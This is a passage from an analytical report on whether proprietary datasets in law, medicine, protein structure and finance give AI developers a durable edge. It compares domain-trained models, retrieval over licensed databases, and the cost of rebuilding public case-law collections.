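3. They merged the result with the model from step 1, by taking a weighted average of the two sets of parameters. This restored most of the general ability that step 2 had eroded.
4. They trained the model on pairs of answers again, in two rounds. For some of the pairs, a model read a document, wrote a question that the document could answer, and later judged competing answers against it. The other round taught planning, searching and staying faithful to sources.
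5. They used reinforcement learning, beginning with single replies and moving on to whole research tasks.

A team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists did this in three months, using no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at any stage. The final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole program cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and outside vendors, and most of that went into research and infrastructure that Thomson Reuters can reuse.

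Thomson gained 5.1 points on legal tests, but GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came within 0.3 points of Thomson's score without any of this training. The first column of figures below averages ten categories of legal test, and the second averages the seven tests that Chen and colleagues list as public.

| Model | Ten legal categories | Seven public legal tests |
|---|---|---|
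| Qwen3.5-397B (starting point) | 73.3 | 63.2 |
| Thomson | 78.4 | 69.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.1 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.3 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6 | 67.4 |

Thomson Reuters itself wrote many of the tests behind the first column. Chen and colleagues give good reasons for this. Published questions leak into other developers' training data, and none of the public tests covers drafting under a practitioner's constraints or research across a live collection of documents. Still, a developer naturally improves at what it chooses to measure. Thomson's lead over the best general models disappears on the public tests, two of which Thomson Reuters also built. Thomson answered 90.8 percent of multiple-choice bar exam questions correctly, while Gemini answered 95.9 percent correctly.

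Nearly 30 percent of Thomson's improvement across the ten categories comes from the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, where its score rose from 70.6 to 85.7. The benchmark tests models on long legal assignments carried out with tools. This gain probably comes more from steps 4 and 5, which taught the model to work with tools, than from knowledge of the law. Scores for legal research reports rose only from 87.3 to 88.9.

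#### Separating the data from the other training

A side experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to isolating what the text contributed. They varied how much of it the model saw (20 to 200 billion tokens), how strongly each batch changed the parameters, and how much of the change they kept when merging, then gave every version the same later training. The versions they trained gently to avoid forgetting did no better on legal or general tasks than a model that had skipped step 2. The versions they trained aggressively, keeping only part of the change, beat that model on both. So the text helped, but only with the aggressive method, which the developers had to find by trial and error.

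The paper plots these results on a standardized scale, so readers can't tell how many of the 5.1 points came from step 2. The experiment may understate the value of the corpus because step 4 also includes questions drawn from proprietary documents, and the model that skipped step 2 could learn from those. It could also overstate that value because a third of the text in step 2 was general. In trials on small models, better general text alone raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 points and scores on a medical reading test by 7.2.

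Chen and colleagues used public text in place of the proprietary corpus when they developed their method on small models, but they did not report how a full-sized model would do with public legal text in step 2. Comparing that model with one trained on the proprietary corpus would be the most useful test of the entrenchment argument, because a rival would be choosing between these two kinds of data.

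Chen and colleagues did compare training with using more computing power per answer. In fusion, the model writes three answers and then combines them into one, at about four times the usual cost. Across four groups of tests, fusion raised Qwen3.5-397B's average score from 65.1 to 71.2 and Thomson's from 71.9 to 73.9. Chen and colleagues take this as an argument for training, because an owner pays for it once, while fusion adds to the cost of every question. The results are also fairly good news for a rival without the archive, since fusion could close about nine-tenths of the gap between the two models' single-answer scores on these tests, and the price of computing tends to fall. Fusion added less to Thomson's score than to Qwen's, which suggests that the gains from training and fusion partly overlap.

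By Chen and colleagues' own estimate, the whole process was worth up to seven months of progress by the leading laboratories. That is a short lead, but Thomson Reuters can repeat the process whenever a better open-weight model appears, and the final run is cheap. The real question is whether the corpus would add another five points to a stronger starting point, or whether a stronger model would already know most of what the corpus teaches. Training GLM-5.2 on the same text would go a long way toward answering it. (In a blind study lawyers did prefer Thomson to general systems, but it had Thomson Reuters's databases to search, so the result says little about training.)

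### Epic's models of patient histories

Medical records differ because almost none are on the web. Epic, the record-system vendor that some competitors accuse of restricting access to records, runs Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records for more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems. Only health systems that contribute data can use it.

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek et al., 2025) describes three models, called Comet, that Epic trained from scratch on the records of 118 million of these patients. Comet treats a patient's chart as a sequence of coded events, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a lab result, and learns to predict the next one. To estimate a risk, it generates many possible continuations of the chart. If a heart attack occurs in 6 of 60 continuations, the estimated risk is 10 percent.

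Waxler and colleagues first trained a range of small models at four fixed budgets of computing power to find the best model size and amount of training data for each. Both grew with roughly the square root of the budget (the exponents were 0.520 and 0.512), so ten times the computing power called for a little over three times as many parameters and training tokens. The largest model, with a billion parameters, processed 1.7 trillion tokens. As prediction error fell, scores on clinical tasks rose along an S-shaped curve, and on most tasks they had not yet leveled off.

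Model size and the amount of training increased while the number of patients stayed the same, so this result does not prove that more patient records make a better model. Epic's dataset contained only 151 billion tokens, so the largest model went through the same charts more than ten times. Measuring the value of additional records would require training models on different numbers of patients, such as 1 million, 10 million and 100 million.

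Waxler and colleagues compared Comet on 78 tasks with conventional models they had trained separately for each task, and the results were mixed. The usual score is the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For readmission to hospital within 30 days, the largest Comet scored 0.770 and the best task-specific model 0.717. Comet also did better on most of the complications of type 2 diabetes. However, it did worse on every diagnosis task for patients with high cholesterol, which its developers could not explain. It also did worse on five of six tasks predicting a new disease, though a different measure, better suited to rare events, put it ahead on all six.

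These are respectable results for one model that wasn't trained for any particular task. But the task-specific models also learned from Cosmos records, so the study compared two ways of using Epic's data. It doesn't show how a company without that data would do.

Epic's newer model provides some indirect evidence. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised the readmission score from 0.772 to 0.799 and cut the error in predicting lab values by 18 to 46 percent. The new model has four times as many parameters, and its training used 2.2 times the computing power but 56 percent fewer tokens, partly because the developers tuned the settings better and shuffled the data more thoroughly. They also recorded more about each patient, such as blood pressure and drug doses, and added data on 49 million children. Because so much changed at once, the results don't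 show how much the extra data contributed.

Epic's earlier work found that training was most efficient at about 1,000 tokens per parameter, but the new paper puts the figure at about 75. At that ratio, a model with a billion parameters would train on 75 billion tokens, less than a quarter of one pass through Epic's new dataset. The ratio describes the efficient use of computing power, not the minimum amount of data. Still, it suggests that a rival with far fewer records, perhaps from a few large hospital groups, could train a model of Comet's size without going through the same charts ten times.

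### Pooled protein structures

Drug companies have run something close to the ideal comparison. Software such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3 predicts the shape of a protein with a drug molecule attached, which helps chemists decide what to make next. These programs learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 measured structures. Only about 10,600 of these contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies hold many more unpublished ones from decades of their own research.

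Apheris, a Berlin company, runs a platform that lets competitors train a model together without showing each other their data. Each company trains a copy on its own computers and sends back only the changed parameters, which the platform combines. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda used it to train OpenFold3, an open alternative to AlphaFold3, on 20,167 private structures. That roughly tripled the drug-related data available for training. The companies started from a public model, and OpenFold3's developers have also released its training data, Business Wire reports.

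The companies then tested the model on 1,056 private structures that they had held back. OpenFold3 put the drug molecule in the right place in 28.9 percent of cases before the joint training on private data and in 46.8 percent afterwards. The share of high-quality predictions of the surface where the drug and protein meet rose from 35.6 to 52.1 percent, according to Apheris' *alphafold is running out of data*.

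The jointly trained model's lead over competitors is smaller than its gain over OpenFold3, because OpenFold3 was not the strongest public model. Against the best public model on each measure, the jointly trained model was ahead by 10 points on placing the drug and 11 on the surface. Premise two depends on the advantage that data gives in the market, which the gain in one particular model will often overstate.

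Tripling the relevant data cut the share of misplaced drug molecules from 71.1 percent to 53.2 percent, a reduction of about a quarter. This fits the power law with β of about 0.27 and E₀ of zero, although two points cannot establish a curve. At that rate, another tripling would lower the error to about 40 percent, so the companies would still benefit substantially from more data.

The gain might be smaller for a company working on different targets, because the test structures came from the same five companies' research programs as the training data, and the model had probably seen related proteins and chemistry. Models trained on public data may also still have room to improve. Callaway (2026) reports that Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open model Boltz-2, doubted that proprietary data had been essential to the results of another tool, from the Alphabet company Isomorphic Labs.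 Corso's team was still making large gains with public data. Those gains are compatible with a benefit from proprietary data, since better methods would improve both the public models and the pooled one.

### How much the public already has

In law and finance, where courts and regulators publish most of the raw material, the gains from training have been modest or have not lasted. Large private collections seem to matter much more for protein structures. The simplest explanation, illustrated with invented numbers in the table above, is that a private archive adds little in a field with plenty of public text and a lot in one with hardly any.

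Law is a harder test of this explanation because Westlaw's headnotes are private, yet the advantage is still small. Chen and colleagues' information retrieval category includes an internal test in which the model must find the headnote that best answers a lawyer's query. Thomson scored 53.6 on the category, up from 49.0 for Qwen. GLM-5.2 also scored 53.6, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 53.8. General models had apparently learned from public text most of the legal reading skill that Thomson learned from the archive.

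For medical records, the explanation is plausible but untested. An earlier study that Waxler and colleagues built on had data on only a few hundred thousand emergency patients, so Cosmos has no public equivalent. But Epic's realistic rival is a hospital group or another vendor with several million patients of its own, and nobody has published a comparison of Comet with a version trained on that many. If more data soon stops improving predictions for common conditions, such a rival could match Epic on readmissions and fall behind only on rare diseases, where even a big hospital group sees few cases.

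The premise also requires customers to notice the difference. No lawyer could detect a gap of 0.3 points between Thomson and GLM-5.2. A chemist might well notice if a program placed 47 of every 100 drug molecules correctly instead of 37, because each wrong prediction can lead to weeks of work on a compound that doesn't bind. But five competing companies share that advantage, and when each trained the model on its own archive alone, the result was worse than the shared model.

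## How much it helps a model to consult a proprietary source

Thomson Reuters trained a model on its own archive, but an open-weight rival could match that model. A proprietary database may be worth more if the model can search it while answering.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a lawyer asks whether a federal court must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. For forty years the answer was generally yes, under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). In June 2024 the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A model connected to a legal database would handle the question roughly like this:

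1. The model turns the question into one or more searches, such as "deference to agency interpretation of ambiguous statute", and may limit them to certain courts or dates.
2. Search software ranks the passages in the database by how well they match. It usually looks for shared words and also compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
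3. The model reads the top results. Legal documents can run to more than 50,000 tokens, so in the system that Chen and colleagues built, a model first extracts the parts that bear on the question. If something is missing, the model searches again.
4. The model writes an answer from what it has read and cites a document for each claim.

A model could easily get this question wrong at the second step. Thousands of judgments apply *Chevron* as good law, and many of them match the lawyer's words at least as well as *Loper Bright* does. The warning that they are out of date is in the citator (Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw), the part of the editorial layer that records how later courts have treated each case. If the search results include the citator's warnings, the model can see that *Chevron* no longer holds and look for the case that overruled it.

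Most current models would answer this question correctly from memory, because *Loper Bright* was big news and their training data covered it widely. The database matters more for a state appeals court ruling from last month that no newspaper covered. That ruling can't be in a model's training data until the next training run, and even then the model may get the citation wrong. The lawyer also needs to open the cited passage and check it, which an answer from memory doesn't allow.

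The owner can also end this access as soon as the contract allows. A small example comes from *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of legal research products by Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems. Vals found a mistake in one of its questions after the vendors had revoked its access late in the evaluation, so it couldn't run the corrected question and had to drop it.

### Legal research tools against general models

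Access to a good database does not guarantee that a model will use it well. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, put just over 200 legal questions to GPT-4, which had no database, and to AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool on 33 percent and LexisNexis's tool on 17 percent. The LexisNexis tool answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, even though LexisNexis owns Shepard's, a service that flags overruled cases.

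The study is now mainly of historical interest, since models and search tools have improved enormously. It also couldn't separate the databases' effect from that of the rest of each product, because nobody outside the two companies knew exactly which models and instructions their tools used. Thomson Reuters first declined to let the team test Westlaw's tool, and agreed only after the team had published results for another Thomson Reuters product.

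In July 2025, Vals ran its own comparison of ChatGPT, three legal products from smaller companies (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), and a group of lawyers working without AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions on US law with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 percent, and presentation for 10 percent.

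The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers scored 69. The legal products averaged 80 percent on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on sources, which is worth 2.4 points in the overall score. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the latest information, although being up to date should be one of the main benefits of a professional database. It did better there because it searched the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases.

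Vals AI concluded that access to proprietary databases makes a product different, even if most of the data in them is public. That may be true, but the products also differed in their models, instructions and search software, any of which could account for the 6-point gap. Vals thought the gap might close once people widely used Deep Research, a mode in which a model searches for much longer before it answers.

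The more serious problem is that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and vLex withdrew before publication, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about the largest proprietary databases. Vals has since added Legal Research Bench, but it ranks models rather than databases.

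### Thomson with and without its databases

Thomson Reuters has run a much larger comparison of its own. Chen and colleagues recruited 35 attorney-editors and asked them to write questions they would actually ask an AI system at work. This produced 3,035 tasks, 2,009 legal and 1,026 general. For each task, an editor saw two anonymous answers side by side and chose one or neither. One answer came from Thomson, which could search legal databases and Reuters news but not the wider web, and the other came from one of five OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search.

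On legal questions, the editors preferred Thomson in 54 to 64 percent of comparisons, depending on the opponent, and preferred the opponent in 26 to 33 percent. On general questions, Thomson's lead was smaller against GPT-5.6 Sol (47 to 34 percent) and GPT-5.6 Terra (43 to 40). But it beat GPT-5.5 by 59 to 27 on these questions, where a legal database could hardly have helped, so some of its lead over that model on legal questions probably came from something other than the database.

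The editors also rated each answer on several qualities, and Chen and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives Thomson's lead in points, with a minus sign where the opponent scored higher.

| Opponent | Legal soundness, legal questions | Completeness, legal questions | Usefulness, legal questions | Usefulness, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
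| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.2 | 6.5 | 5.7 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 7.2 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | −9.3 |

Thomson Reuters's answers were more complete and more useful, but barely sounder. That is surprising if the main point of a licensed database is to keep a model from relying on bad law. Perhaps general models with web search rarely make that mistake on everyday questions, or the editors did not check every citation closely enough to catch it. People who work with the company's material every day may also favor answers built from it, even when they don't know which system wrote them.

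This comparison can't show how much of the lead came from the databases, because the model, the sources and the instructions all differed. But Chen and colleagues also tested the full system against a version of Thomson that could search only Reuters news. The editors preferred the full system on legal questions, by 57 percent to 24, but slightly preferred the news-only version on general questions, by 39 percent to 32.

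Both versions used the same model, so this comparison is much better evidence about the databases. It still overstates what a competitor would lose without them, because the news-only version had no legal sources, not even the websites where courts publish their judgments, which any real competitor would have. The full system also had detailed instructions, which may explain part of the gap.

Andrew Bean, a research scientist at Thomson Reuters, told Gillin about a fairer comparison. The company's internal tests scored research answers for completeness and for whether the citations supported the claims. Thomson was broadly competitive with leading models when all of them had only the web, and roughly equal or slightly better when it was connected to Thomson Reuters content. That is a much smaller improvement than one would expect from the 57 to 24 result. The most likely reason is that the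 open web is a decent substitute for a legal database on many questions, but not for a news archive.

Chen and colleagues also kept the sources the same and varied the model. Experts wrote 53 complex legal research questions, and every model answered them with the same software and research tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.8, Kimi K3 (an open-weight Chinese model) 89.8, GLM-5.2 89.0, and Thomson, which Thomson Reuters had trained to use these tools, 88.9. GPT-5.4 scored 85.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6. Three of the other companies' models did at least as well as Thomson, so a general developer with a license to the databases would apparently not need to train its own legal model.

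### Clinical tools against general models

Medicine has more independent studies, and they contradict each other. Most involve OpenEvidence, a start-up whose assistant answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, some of it licensed from journals. Fewer include UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. It is the better test of the entrenchment argument because Wolters Kluwer also owns the reference work the assistant draws on.

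In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study by researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, and the University of Texas at Austin. They gave both tools and three general models 500 exam-style questions and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reported these scores:

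| System | Exam questions (percent correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

In a third test, twelve clinicians graded answers to 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked their hospital's internal version of GPT. The general models again scored highest, and the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

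Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and said the general models had probably seen the published test questions in training. The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had asked for automated access to OpenEvidence to help build a competing tool and it had refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, stood by the results and the team's disclosures. UpToDate's owner complained that the sample was small and nobody could reproduce it.

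The training data claim is a good objection to the exam questions and HealthBench, but it doesn't apply to the 100 hospital questions, which were never public. The researchers added the hospital questions because peer reviewers had raised the same concern, and two outside experts told Spichak that these questions were the most persuasive part of the study.

Three days after the study came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). This led to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 physicians, each working within their own specialty, compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. The general models were Claude Opus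 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search.

Feng and colleagues measured a system's margin as the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. This time OpenEvidence won, by 24.7 points on accuracy and 38.8 on the quality of its sources, its largest lead. Its accuracy margin was smaller on HealthBench questions, at 14.1 points. Answer length may have contributed to its lead, because raters judged longer answers more accurate and GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter one.

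OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2 percent of the physicians finished it. Feng and colleagues disclose all of this, and the margins stayed positive among doctors without OpenEvidence accounts. Still, each study took its real questions from users of one kind of tool, and that kind of tool performed best in each. Oermann told Palmer that NYU doctors tended to ask short questions, while the questions in the OpenEvidence set were far longer.

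Two other tests used questions from neither side's users. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents a benchmark of 1,100 cases that primary care doctors might refer to a specialist. It measures how often a system's advice could cause severe harm, most often by leaving out something important. Palmer reports that in a July 2026 update, four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4 percent of cases, and general models in 8.9 to 24.6 percent. But combinations of general models also did better than single ones, so some of the clinical tools' advantage may be available without any special source. UpToDate was not among the tools tested.

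Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on Chinese-language questions. Every system answered at least 311 of the 319 questions on guideline knowledge correctly, so a guideline database could hardly have improved the answers. OpenEvidence came first on cases built from real laboratory reports, where the system had to work out the problem for itself, but only seventh on cases that stated the question and gave the necessary facts. The researchers tested OpenEvidence through its website and the other models under different conditions, so they warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems as a class.

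None of the four studies separates the effect of the source from the effect of the model. OpenEvidence and Wolters Kluwer don't publish which models their tools run on, and a clinical tool may do well because of careful instructions or a format that suits doctors. There is reasonably good evidence that specialized clinical tools make fewer dangerous errors, but almost none that this comes from literature competitors can't get. The one tool built on a wholly owned reference work finished last on both published tests in the only study that included it.

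### Financial data feeds

The cleanest experiment so far is in finance. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested the same models on the same 500 questions with and without a licensed data feed. Each question had one numerical answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. The feed came from Daloopa, a company that extracts figures from the filings, earnings releases and investor presentations of more than 4,000 public companies. Without the feed, the models had only web search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with extended reasoning switched on.

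| Model | Web search only | Web search and data feed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8 | 90.8 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2 | 90.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8 | 89.2 | 18.4 |

The 71-point gain mostly reflects the limits of Claude's web tool and how Claude used it. The tool returned short extracts instead of whole documents, and in 55 percent of cases Claude kept searching or did not commit to an answer. The other two models could open full filings and read their tables, so a gain of about 20 points is a better estimate of what the feed added.

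Even that estimate is probably too high. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa and drew both the questions and the answers from its database, so the feed was bound to contain what the models needed. Analysts would also ask many questions that no single feed covers. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones are likely to find more of the figures on the web.

The figures come from documents that companies publish. Daloopa extracts and checks them and puts them in a standard format. Others can do the same work, and several data companies sell the result. Daloopa's feed can therefore be very useful without being exclusive, so in finance the second premise of the entrenchment argument can hold while the first fails.

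The feed also made the choice of model much less important. The best and worst models were 51 points apart with web search alone, but with the feed all were within 5 points, including a smaller Claude model that Kim and Huang tested only with the feed. Many of the remaining errors came from fiscal-year labels, which differ between companies. "Fiscal 2024" may end in March 2024 for one company and March 2025 for another, so a model can return a genuine figure for the wrong year. *FinFIRST* (2026), a newer benchmark of search agents, is meant to test this kind of matching, which general web-search tests leave out, and whether the agent relied on an authoritative source.

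### An experiment that would settle it

An ideal experiment would keep the model, its instructions, the search software and the number of searches the same, and change only the source. It would compare five conditions:

1. No source at all.
2. The open web.
3. The best collection that a competitor could lawfully assemble.
4. The owner's raw documents.
5. The owner's raw documents with the editorial layer.

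Comparing the third condition with the fourth would measure the value of a more complete collection, and comparing the fourth with the fifth would measure the value of the editorial layer. Kim and Huang's experiment covers roughly the second and fifth conditions, and Thomson Reuters's comparison with the news-only version covers roughly the first and fifth.

The test questions should come from professionals who use neither the owner's product nor its competitors' products. Enough of the questions should depend on recent changes, because an average over everyday questions can hide a large benefit on the few where an outdated source leads to a serious mistake. Graders should check the citations as well as the answers. Repeating the test with a weaker and a stronger model would show whether the source helps less as models improve.

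Thomson Reuters could do most of this now. It already runs competitors' models on its research tools, so it would only have to run them again on the web and on a free collection of judgments. An outsider would need the owner's permission. OpenEvidence told Palmer that it grants automated access case by case and doesn't allow multiple-choice benchmarks, and Wolters Kluwer says it evaluates each request.

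## When rivals can do without the data

The third premise of the entrenchment argument is that rivals have no adequate substitute for the owner's data. A substitute has to satisfy the customers a rival hopes to win, but it doesn't have to resemble the owner's database. Customers who use the same data may need quite different things from it.

Credit ratings are a good example. An investor who wants to know how likely a company is to default can look at its accounts, the price of its bonds or another agency's rating. But a fund whose rules limit it to bonds that S&P rates BBB− or higher needs S&P's own rating, even if another forecast is more accurate.

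Lawyers differ in the same way. A company that wants AI to review its contracts needs little case law. A litigator filing a brief needs nearly all of it. A 2025 commentary, National Law Review's *Integration Without Access*, considers even 99 percent coverage too little. Yet few litigators rely on a single tool. Alexi, the start-up that sells AI-written memos, acknowledges in its counterclaims that lawyers must check the cited cases and do further research through their own subscription to a database such as Fastcase. For these customers, the AI product only has to be good at finding cases. That makes a substitute easier to find, though the owner keeps a paying subscriber. (The European legal test of indispensability is harder for a rival to meet, because it also counts substitutes that nobody has built yet.)

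### Public collections

Harvard Law School's library scanned about 40 million pages of court reports between 2013 and 2018 for its Caselaw Access Project. The collection has about 6.7 million decisions, from colonial times to around 2020. Ravel Law, a start-up that LexisNexis later bought, paid for the scanning, and its contract restricted commercial use of the full collection until 2024. Anyone can now download the collection and train a model on it. But Harvard scanned only official printed reports, so the collection leaves out most trial court rulings and "unpublished" opinions, which courts don't designate as precedent.

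CourtListener, a free site run by Free Law Project, covers some of what Harvard's scans miss. Its software collects new opinions from court websites, and volunteers donate federal filings they have paid to download. But the software can collect only what courts put online. An unpublished ruling from the 1990s may exist only in a clerk's files and in Westlaw or LexisNexis. Such rulings carry little weight as precedent, but litigators still want to know how a judge treated similar facts.

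Much medical literature is free, but very few patient records are. PubMed Central, the US government's archive, holds more than ten million full-text articles, although only some have licenses that allow reuse. Medical societies post many of their guidelines online, but the US government closed its central collection in 2018 when funding ended, so a newcomer has to gather them and work out which ones conflict. That work may not matter much for AI, since the models Zhao and colleagues tested had already learned the guidelines well.

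The best-known public set of hospital records, MIMIC, comes from one hospital in Boston. Researchers can get it free after taking a short course and signing an agreement, but the license allows only scientific research. It covers a few hundred thousand patients, about a thousandth as many as Epic's Cosmos. A disease that affects one patient in 50,000 would have about six cases in a set of 300,000 patients and about 6,000 in Cosmos. MIMIC is good enough for developing a method or studying common events in intensive care, but it can't replace Cosmos in a commercial product that predicts rare diseases.

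In finance, the US securities regulator's EDGAR database has company filings going back to the 1990s, and in 2009 its larger filers began tagging the figures in their accounts so that software could read them. Legal AI companies use it too, such as Sweden's Legora, which lets lawyers search EDGAR while they draft documents for a share offering or compare merger agreements. Free price quotes, however, typically lag by about 15 minutes, which is fine for valuing a company but useless to a trader. US rules require ratings agencies to publish their rating histories, but let them wait a year before adding a rating that the issuer paid for.

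In science, publishers make roughly half of new articles free to read, but much of the older literature is still behind paywalls. The Protein Data Bank is an excellent substitute for private data in predicting the shape of an ordinary protein, but a poor one in predicting where a drug molecule sits in a protein, as the drug companies' joint training of OpenFold3 showed. Customers have also started to accept free indexing of the literature. In 2024 Sorbonne University replaced Web of Science, a commercial index of articles and citations, with the free index OpenAlex. France's national research organization, CNRS, dropped Elsevier's Scopus the same year.

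### Buying from a second owner

One owner's refusal to sell data matters much less if another owner will sell similar data. Legal start-ups relied on such alternatives for years. Alexi alleges that Westlaw and LexisNexis both declined to license their databases for automated use, while Fastcase supplied Alexi, Ross, Casetext and others. After Fastcase merged with vLex in 2023, a vLex manager told Alexi that the company had decided not to license vLex's own content to legal technology companies, although Fastcase's US cases were still available. A few months later, vLex launched its own AI research assistant.

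The same could happen with other suppliers. Legora gets its US statutes and regulations from Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of UpToDate. But Wolters Kluwer also sells Libra, an AI workspace for lawyers, so it is already a potential competitor of Legora (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

### Rebuilding the collection

The National Law Review commentary predicted that Legora would assemble its own case law by licensing some of it from smaller vendors and gathering the rest. About a year later, in the summer of 2026, Legora announced that it had done much of this. Its collection has every reported Supreme Court decision, federal appeals decisions from 1924, reported federal trial court decisions from 1932 and state appellate decisions from 1950 (1960 for Alaska). Legora adds new decisions every 24 hours, and staff check the text of each case by hand. The collection still lacks unpublished opinions from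 before 2008, most trial court opinions, and court filings. Legora says it will add these in the order customers ask for them.

This is the best counterexample to Alexi's claim that only three companies have comprehensive databases of American case law. But it comes from a seller's announcement, and nobody has published a count of the Westlaw decisions missing from Legora. Rebuilding a legal database may be easier outside the United States. According to Sacra's *$23M/year Legora for civil law*, the Italian start-up Lexroom spent a year assembling more than six million statutes, circulars and official guidelines. Italian law relies more on codes than on precedent, so a missing judgment matters less.

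The editorial layer is harder to rebuild, and the hardest part is a citator that reliably flags overruled cases. Ambrogi (2026), in *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, lists vLex, Paxton, Descrybe and Midpage among the companies that have built citators in recent years. Filevine, which sells case-management software, has added another. Its citator checks the passage a lawyer wants to rely on rather than labeling the whole case, and Filevine's chief executive says it performs at least as well as the established products.

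Those products are easier to match than their reputation suggests. Ambrogi describes a 2018 study in which the librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 citations that at least one of three commercial citators had marked as negative treatment. All three agreed on only 53 of them. Hellyer found that LexisNexis's Shepard's missed or mislabeled 33 percent of the citations, Westlaw's KeyCite 38 percent and Bloomberg Law's BCite 72 percent. These are not error rates for all citations, because the sample included only those with at least one warning, and a Filevine manager brought the study up. Still, lawyers have paid for these tools for decades, so a newcomer doesn't have to be perfect to be acceptable. A repeat of Hellyer's study that included the new citators would be useful.

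Legora announced its own citator on September 14, 2026, and is hiring attorney-editors to support it, according to Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*. Legora's *The full picture of current law* describes the "ontology" as a map that breaks the law into separate propositions and records how they connect. The attorney-editors set standards for what Legora collects and check its accuracy. Legora's decision to hire editors, as Thomson Reuters does, suggests that it doesn't expect software alone to be enough.

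### What Ross paid in 2017

Ross bought its judgments from Casemaker, then a small competitor of Westlaw. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Ross paid $900,000 for a permanent license to the database and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for new decisions. The total over ten years would be $1.4 million.

No company has published what it cost to rebuild such a database, so the other two rows of the table are rough guesses. The second row assumes 40 million pages, as at Harvard, and 20 cents a page for scanning and correction. The third assumes that a newcomer starts from Harvard's free scans and spends $2 million to fill gaps. Both assume five employees at $150,000 a year to collect new decisions.

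| Way of getting US case law | Initial cost | Ten years of updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross's contract with Casemaker | $0.9 million | $0.5 million | $1.4 million |
| Rebuilding from printed volumes | $8 million | $7.5 million | $15.5 million |
| Rebuilding from Harvard's scans | $2 million | $7.5 million | $9.5 million |

On these assumptions, rebuilding costs seven to eleven times as much as buying did. Casemaker could sell cheaply because it had already paid to collect the judgments and could sell copies to many customers, whereas a newcomer has to pay the whole cost itself.

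The estimates are consistent with Alexi's allegation that recreating Fastcase's database would cost "many millions of dollars." Alexi raised about $11 million in its main funding round, so rebuilding could have used up most or all of it. Harvey, a much larger legal AI company, raised $550 million in September 2026 (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). It could pay for the most expensive option with less than 3 percent of that.

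Alexi's allegation that rebuilding the data would take years or decades is less convincing. The company argues that judgments from before the digital era are not publicly available online, which is hard to reconcile with Harvard's scans. The scanning took about five years, but nobody has to repeat it, and Legora seems to have built its collection much faster. Alexi also benefits from making the data look scarce, because its counterclaims depend on that scarcity. Its argument is much stronger for unpublished opinions and trial court rulings.

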